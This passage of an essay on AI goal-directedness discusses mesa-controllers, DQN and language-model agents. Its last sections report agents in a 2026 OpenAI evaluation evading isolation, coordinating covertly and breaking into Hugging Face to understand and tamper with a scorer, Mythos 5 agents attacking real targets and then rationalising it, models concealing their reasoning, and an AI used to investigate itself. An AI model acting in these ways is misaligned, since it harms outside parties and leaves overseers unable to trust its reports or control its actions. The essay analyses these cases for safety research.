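Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, replied in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that the definition leaves out many powerful systems. Demski separates two things that people call optimisation. In selection, a procedure tries out explicit options, finds out how good each one is, and outputs the best. In control, a system gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile flies a single path, every turn affects what it can do next, and it never finds out how the other paths would have gone. (This isn't Winning's use of "selection", in which even a light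 switch selects.)

The two are not equally easy to measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, had suggested measuring optimisation by how small a target a process hits in a space of possibilities. One can write this in bits as

$$\text{power} = \log_2 \frac{N}{n}$$

where $N$ is the number of possibilities and $n$ is the number at least as good as the actual result. A program that scores 1,024 designs and outputs the single best one gets 10 bits, and nobody need argue about the 1,024. A thermostat that keeps a room within a one-degree band has no such list. If the room could otherwise have ended up anywhere in a 16-degree range, the thermostat gets 4 bits. If it could only have varied by 8 degrees, the thermostat gets 3. Somebody has to decide what would have happened without it.

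A system can combine control and search. A chess program can't take its moves back, so playing a game is control, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible ones. Demski thinks such a program is clearly agent-like, and suspects that systems become agent-like somewhat before that stage. Demski also counts plants as controllers, describing them as very complex thermostats that have no obvious represented target but still achieve complicated things.

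Demski tried several ways of making the distinction between selection and control exact, and was satisfied with none. The most promising defined control as optimisation in which every output counts as it happens, not just the final one. But this definition would count evolution, a standard case of selection, as control, because every organism it produces has to live in the world. Demski ended by wondering whether selection and control are two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

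### What counts as a mesa-controller

Two years later, in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), Demski applied the distinction to what networks learn. A mesa-controller is any learned strategy that effectively steers towards an objective. It may search for good plans, work like a thermostat, or consist of effective interventions the network has memorised.

Richard Ngo objected that this covers every highly competent policy, and a commenter on the post asked how "mesa-controller" differed from "capable". Adam Shimi suggested making goal-directedness the criterion. Demski proposed a smaller change, requiring only that a mesa-controller not be totally myopic. A system that answers each question without regard for what happens afterward doesn't steer the world anywhere, even if its answers are bad.

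Demski admitted being unsure how to define "totally myopic", and the thermostat shows why it is difficult. A thermostat responds only to the present reading. If that makes it myopic, the new condition excludes one of Demski's own examples. If it counts as non-myopic because its outputs push the temperature the same way day after day, the condition adds nothing to the requirement that a mesa-controller steer.

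Shimi's criterion would also require a choice between two notions of goal-directedness. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* distinguishes a behavioural notion, roughly that the intentional stance predicts the system well, from a mechanistic one, which concerns how a system represents and uses a goal. Under the behavioural notion, most competent policies would probably still qualify, and Ngo's objection would apply again.

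None of this bears directly on Winning's claim, because Demski and Winning use the word "controller" differently. Demski's controllers steer towards an objective by definition, and Demski says that what goes on inside them doesn't matter, whereas Winning classifies something as a controller by what goes on inside it. A Watt governor, which steadies an engine very well, should count as a controller for Demski but is only a regulator for Winning. A light switch is a controller for Winning, even though it isn't steering towards anything. The fact that every mesa-controller has an objective therefore doesn't show whether a controller in Winning's sense needs one.

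### Whether harm depends on having a goal

Demski gives a practical reason for the broad definition. A system that searches and an equally effective one that doesn't are equally concerning, because their consequences are the same, and people work on inner alignment to prevent those consequences. If systems without search turn out to be less dangerous, they are an easier case, but the definition should still include them.

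It is also hard to say where search stops. Suppose a program must find the $x$ that maximises

$$U(x) = 6x - x^2$$

A brute-force program tries many values and keeps the best. Newton's method starts with a guess $x$ and replaces it with $x - U'(x)/U''(x)$. When $U'(x) = 6 - 2x$, this goes from 0 to 3 in one step. A program that can do some calculus solves $6 - 2x = 0$ directly, and a lookup table just stores the number 3. Demski describes a continuum from brute-force search to what he calls dumb lookup tables, and proposes to include all of it instead of choosing a cutoff.

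The programs are equally effective only while the problem stays the same. If someone changes the formula to $8x - x^2$, any program that takes the formula as input will find 4, but the table will still give 3. Demski's conditional statement is surely right, since two systems that do the same thing in every situation do the same harm. But developers can test only some situations, and how a system works is good evidence about what it will do in the others.

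Demski's post also contains an argument for the other side. A system with no represented objective may pick up a bad habit in training, but it has little reason to pick up further bad habits that push in the same direction. Suppose it makes ten mistakes in new surroundings, each as likely to help some outcome as to hinder it. The chance that all ten push the same way is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{512}$$

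A system that represented "reach something red" as its goal would push towards red things every time. So it seems a system must represent a goal to be misaligned in one consistent direction.

The calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent, but a fairly simple mechanism can make them occur together. A cart that always steers towards the reddest thing in view would head for the red objects every time in the maze with blue doors, without representing any goal. The language model that kept picking up useless keys in Arghal and colleagues' study may be a milder case. But the cart has only one way of reaching what it steers towards. If a red ball lay behind a sheet of glass, the cart would press against the glass, whereas a system that represented the ball as its goal and had information about glass might go round. The argument therefore works for harms that need a variety of steps towards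 one end, but not for harms that come from repeating one response.

A thermostat wired backwards can badly overheat a house, but the householder will notice on the first day. Alignment researchers worry more about a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it has an opportunity to do otherwise. In 2019 Demski thought that a controller without internal search might be severely misaligned, but not by explicitly planning a treacherous turn. In 2021 Demski added that a system could plan without searching, by combining separate knowledge of a goal and of the world. Training could then improve its knowledge of the world while leaving a bad goal in place, and the system might cooperate with training so that it could pursue that goal later.

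Demski doesn't think this justifies giving up the broader category, but accepts that researchers may have more success with a definition based on explicitly represented values. Hubinger and colleagues are closer to Demski's view than their strict definition suggests. They say in a footnote that they are ultimately worried about optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

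### Whether training gives a system a goal

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) uses a system's history to determine whether it has goals, and argues that reinforcement learning can give a system goals but supervised learning can't.

In supervised learning, the system gets the correct output for each input. AlexNet, an image classifier, learned this way to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, and the label it gave one picture had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, the system gets a score instead of a correct answer, and its actions affect what input it gets next. DQN learned to play Atari video games from only the picture on the screen and the game's score.

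DQN keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action it adjusts the estimate according to an error much like the critic's in an actor-critic system:

$$R + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

$R$ and $\gamma$ are again the reward and the discount, and $a'$ is the best action in the new situation $s'$. In a small game, opening a chest earns 1 point and ends the game. Climbing a ladder earns nothing but leads to a room where taking a jewel earns 10 points and ends the game. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and the system corrects the whole error each time. When it first takes the jewel, the estimate for taking it becomes 10. The next time it climbs the ladder, the error is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$, so the estimate for climbing becomes 9, while the estimate for opening the chest never exceeds 1. From then on,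 the system climbs the ladder because climbing leads to the jewel.

On Butlin's account, a system has goals if it has learned to produce some of its outputs by a process that is sensitive to how those outputs contribute to reward over a whole episode. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value. Thermostats don't learn, so they don't qualify. Neither does a program that plans its moves using a model of the world that its programmers supplied.

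The learning attic flap doesn't qualify as an agent either, although it is strongly goal-directed in Winning's sense. Its choice among six tables is close to a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines, in which a system has to find the best option and its earlier choices don't alter its situation. Butlin says that systems for solving bandit problems generally aren't agents, because they don't need to exploit how their outputs affect later inputs. Demski counts bandit problems as control, because the player really wins or loses money on every pull.

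DQN with its learning switched off is the opposite case. Butlin says it still has goals, because past learning explains what it does. But Winning's summary of strong goal-directedness requires a system to change its mapping in response to outcomes, which DQN no longer does.

A copy of DQN is a more troublesome case for Butlin. Engineers could record what DQN does in each situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. The two networks would play alike, but Butlin accepts that only DQN would have a goal, just as he accepts that a perfect replica of a living person, formed by chance in a swamp, wouldn't immediately be an agent. DQN climbs the ladder because climbing led to the jewel, while the copy climbs because it was trained to do what DQN did. This difference in history doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict what the network on their computer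 will do next.

This gives a standard for judging a system's outputs as successes or failures. Butlin adds that it isn't an account of what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, so it leaves open whether the system has intentions.

Language models trained only to predict the next word have no goals by Butlin's criterion, because in that training their outputs don't affect their later inputs. This changes if developers then reward a model for the outcome of a long series of actions. Butlin grants that a chatbot could act instrumentally if it could predict how a user would respond, evaluate where the conversation might go and use both to decide what to say.

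Other researchers mean less by goal-related words. In the behavioural selection model of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, "motivation" only summarises a system's input-output behaviour. DQN and its copy would have the same motivation in this sense, and a light switch could have one too. This usage is convenient for predicting what AI systems will do. But such a motivation is compatible with either of Winning's grades or with neither, so finding one in an AI system doesn't show that the system intends anything.

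### Four artificial systems

The table applies Winning's grades to four systems and gives the kind of evidence each verdict needs. Winning doesn't discuss all four systems, so the entries are what the definitions seem to imply.

| System | Weakly goal-directed? | Strongly goal-directed? | Has intentions? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braitenberg vehicle | Not by the definition of targeting | No | No | Its wiring |
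| Digital guided missile | Yes | No | No | Its circuits, and whether a miss changes its rules |
| Game-playing network after training | Unclear | No | No sign of it | Experiments on its internal values |
| Language-model agent with tools and memory | In some tasks | Arguably | Not established | Experiments on its notes and internal values, as well as logs |

A Braitenberg vehicle is a small cart with two light sensors in front and a motor for each of its two wheels. In one version the wires cross, so that the left sensor drives the right wheel. If $s_L$ and $s_R$ are the sensor readings, $d$ is the distance between the wheels and $k$ is a constant, the cart turns left at the rate

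$$\omega = \frac{k\,(s_L - s_R)}{d}$$

With a lamp on the left, $s_L$ is larger, the right wheel runs faster, and the cart turns towards the lamp. An observer would say that it was pursuing the light. But the signals vary continuously, so Winning would call the cart a regulator. Giving it digital sensors and a few fixed motor speeds would turn it into two controllers. The cart still wouldn't meet Winning's definition of targeting, because neither controller adjusts the other. However, Winning's shorter description of targeting, tracking a detected object, does seem to fit the cart.

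Suppose the builder now gives each wheel its own speed controller, and each sensor adjusts the set-point of a controller. The cart is then capable of targeting, even if it follows the same path across the floor as before and only someone who opened it up could tell the difference. This is awkward for the grade, because the added controllers do nothing that an observer would call aiming.

The guided missile is the easiest case because its design is documented. Demski remarks that a missile may have a simple model of the world for tracking its target, and that it probably plans by formula, not by search. Having such a model wouldn't change the missile's place in the table, because predicting where the aircraft will be in a second helps it steer but doesn't involve comparing the results of different actions. The missile also isn't an optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define the term, and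 because it doesn't learn, it has no goal on Butlin's account.

Nobody designs the internal parts of a game-playing network such as DQN. Suppose DQN has learned a game in which the player slides a paddle under a falling ball. The paddle follows the ball, but targeting requires one controller that adjusts another, and the paddle's movement on the screen doesn't show whether the network contains such an arrangement. A researcher would have to find an internal value that encodes the ball's position, change it, and see whether the paddle moved to match.

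DQN also picks the action with the highest estimated value, which looks similar to Winning's preference-based control. But $Q(s,a)$ is a single number attached to an action, so the network can learn that climbing has a value of 9 without representing the jewel that gives it that value.

A chess program that searches comes close to what Winning requires. It can use the same encoding for the position on the board and for the positions it might bring about, it ranks some of these above others, and it treats its own moves as options and its opponent's as outside its control. Someone who finds it absurd to credit the program with choices could appeal to Sterelny's condition that beliefs be relevant to many kinds of behaviour, since the program can only move pieces. It would be harder to deny choices to a program that came equally close while acting in the wider world.

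A language-model agent is a model that works on a task over many steps. It writes text, some of which consists of commands to tools such as a web browser, and the results become part of its next input. Many agents can also store notes and read them later. An agent's input and output text are both made of discrete units, so it meets Winning's requirement for categories. The requirement for a single control parameter is harder to meet. An agent that edits files, sends messages and runs programs resembles the factory robot that repairs some machines and scraps others, which Winning wouldn't count as a controller. The agent as a whole may therefore be an observer-worker system that contains or operates controllers. If its job is to set a building's temperature, it controls that temperature.

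Whether an artificial agent is weakly goal-directed depends on its task. An agent that keeps a camera pointed at a moving animal is plainly tracking something, but one that tidies a spreadsheet has no obvious target.

For strong goal-directedness, the difficulty lies in where the agent stops. Write $x$ for its present input and $m$ for its notes. Its output and its new notes are then

$$y = f(x, m), \qquad m' = g(m, x, y, v)$$

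where $v$ is its own verdict on how the last attempt went. If the notes are one more input, the mapping $f$ never changes, and the agent isn't strongly goal-directed. If they belong to the agent, then its way of responding to $x$ does change with its verdicts on results, as Winning requires. The same doubt arose about thirst. I​n practice an experimenter could at least find out whether the verdicts do any work, by changing "that failed" to "that worked" in the notes and watching whether the agent tries the same thing again.

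To have intentions, an agent must also have preferences about states of affairs that it has beliefs about. These are easier to investigate when the agent can use tools. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a model in a conversation has no firm distinction between acting and talking. If it makes two contradictory statements, nobody can check which one it acts on. An agent that runs commands does more than assert things, so an investigator can compare its statements with its actions.

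The experiment with rats and food pellets suggests a test. An experimenter could let an agent learn that an action produces a certain kind of file, tell it separately that such files are now worthless, and see whether it stops taking the action without further trials. But a language model has been trained on a lot of text about people who abandon pointless tasks, so it might stop because that is what usually happens next in such text. Using invented objects and unfamiliar rules would make that explanation less likely. Researchers would also want to find the relevant representation inside the model and show that the agent's actions depend on it.

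*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, from September 2026, concludes that there is no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality or the kinds of agency that people attribute to them. This conclusion is about the evidence so far, so one could accept it and still think that the best agents of 2026 are much more likely to have intentions than a missile is.

### What motivated OpenAI's agents

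In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

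They write that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the agents' answers, and not by stealing the answers. The evidence for this claim about the agents' aims is more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that the most common reason the agents gave for joining, in that reasoning, was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

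Some of the agents' behaviour supports the claim, even if we don't trust what they wrote. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had found a general way to produce the right answers, so stolen answers would have added very little. Yet they kept working for days on how the evaluation marked its results. The claim is therefore well supported as a summary of behaviour, which is all that "motivation" means in the behavioural selection model.

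Weak goal-directedness doesn't describe the episode very well. The agents had inferred from a published paper about the evaluation that there was a check on how they had obtained their answers, and they were trying to get round it. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI hadn't implemented the check. Like the cat at an empty mousehole, then, the agents couldn't have been guided by signals from the check. Whatever kept them trying must have been in the agents themselves or in the messages they exchanged.

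The evidence for strong goal-directedness is better. When one agent posted a method that worked against Hugging Face and another reproduced it, hundreds of others abandoned their projects to use it. Later the attack produced nothing useful about the scorer, and activity dropped, though this is weaker evidence than the rush to join because many of the agents' runs had also ended by then. We would expect a strongly goal-directed system to change its behaviour in response to success and failure. It is less clear which system had the goal. An agent that read about a success and changed its plans was responding to an outcome that another agent had obtained and evaluated, so the strongly goal-directed system might be the group together with its message board.

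Evidence that the agents had intentions would have to show that they compared possible results and acted on the comparison. In some transcripts they appear to do this, writing that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joining it because it would help the others. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, though agents who thought they were already disqualified had less to lose. If the written reasoning describes what produced these actions, at least some agents had something close to intentions in Winning's sense.

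*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* discusses the philosopher Grindrod's argument that a language model's words can refer to things because the model uses a mapping between its internal states and the world. According to the paper, even if Grindrod is right, it doesn't follow that the model performs the mapping intentionally. An agent's sentence about understanding the scorer could therefore be meaningful and refer to the scorer without expressing an intention the agent had.

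Models also leave things out when they explain themselves. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* describes an experiment in which researchers slipped hints into test questions. When the models used a hint to change their answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The problem has persisted since those models came out in early 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute studied an incident in which agents based on Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, attempted an unauthorised attack on real targets. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the institute edited the model's record of its work to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, and went on to justify itself by concluding that its targets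 were simulated.

If the model had attacked only because it believed the targets weren't real, evidence that they were real should have made attacks rarer. The stated reason was therefore probably not the real one. The model may still have had an intention, since it may have strongly preferred to finish the task and produced the excuse afterwards, as people do. But a model's stated reasons are a poor guide to what its intention was.

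The OpenAI investigation also had far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, though Greenblatt puts its share of the activity at only about 5%. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk told reporters that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' own reasoning. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the investigators as saying they weren't confident they would have noticed if GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them.

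An experiment would be more informative than further reading. Researchers could rerun the same agents, convince half of them that nothing checked how they got their answers, and see whether that half left the scorer alone. If those agents submitted the answers they already had and stopped, that would be good evidence that a belief about the scorer and a preference for passing had jointly produced the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this because they had no access to the unreleased model that did most of the attacking.

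They also could not say much about whether the agents had goals in Butlin's sense, because the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. They do mention OpenAI's statement that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If training rewarded agents for passing by whatever means, that would support attributing to them the goal of getting a pass from the scorer. If it never rewarded anything of the kind, the behaviour would need another explanation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to be able to determine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.
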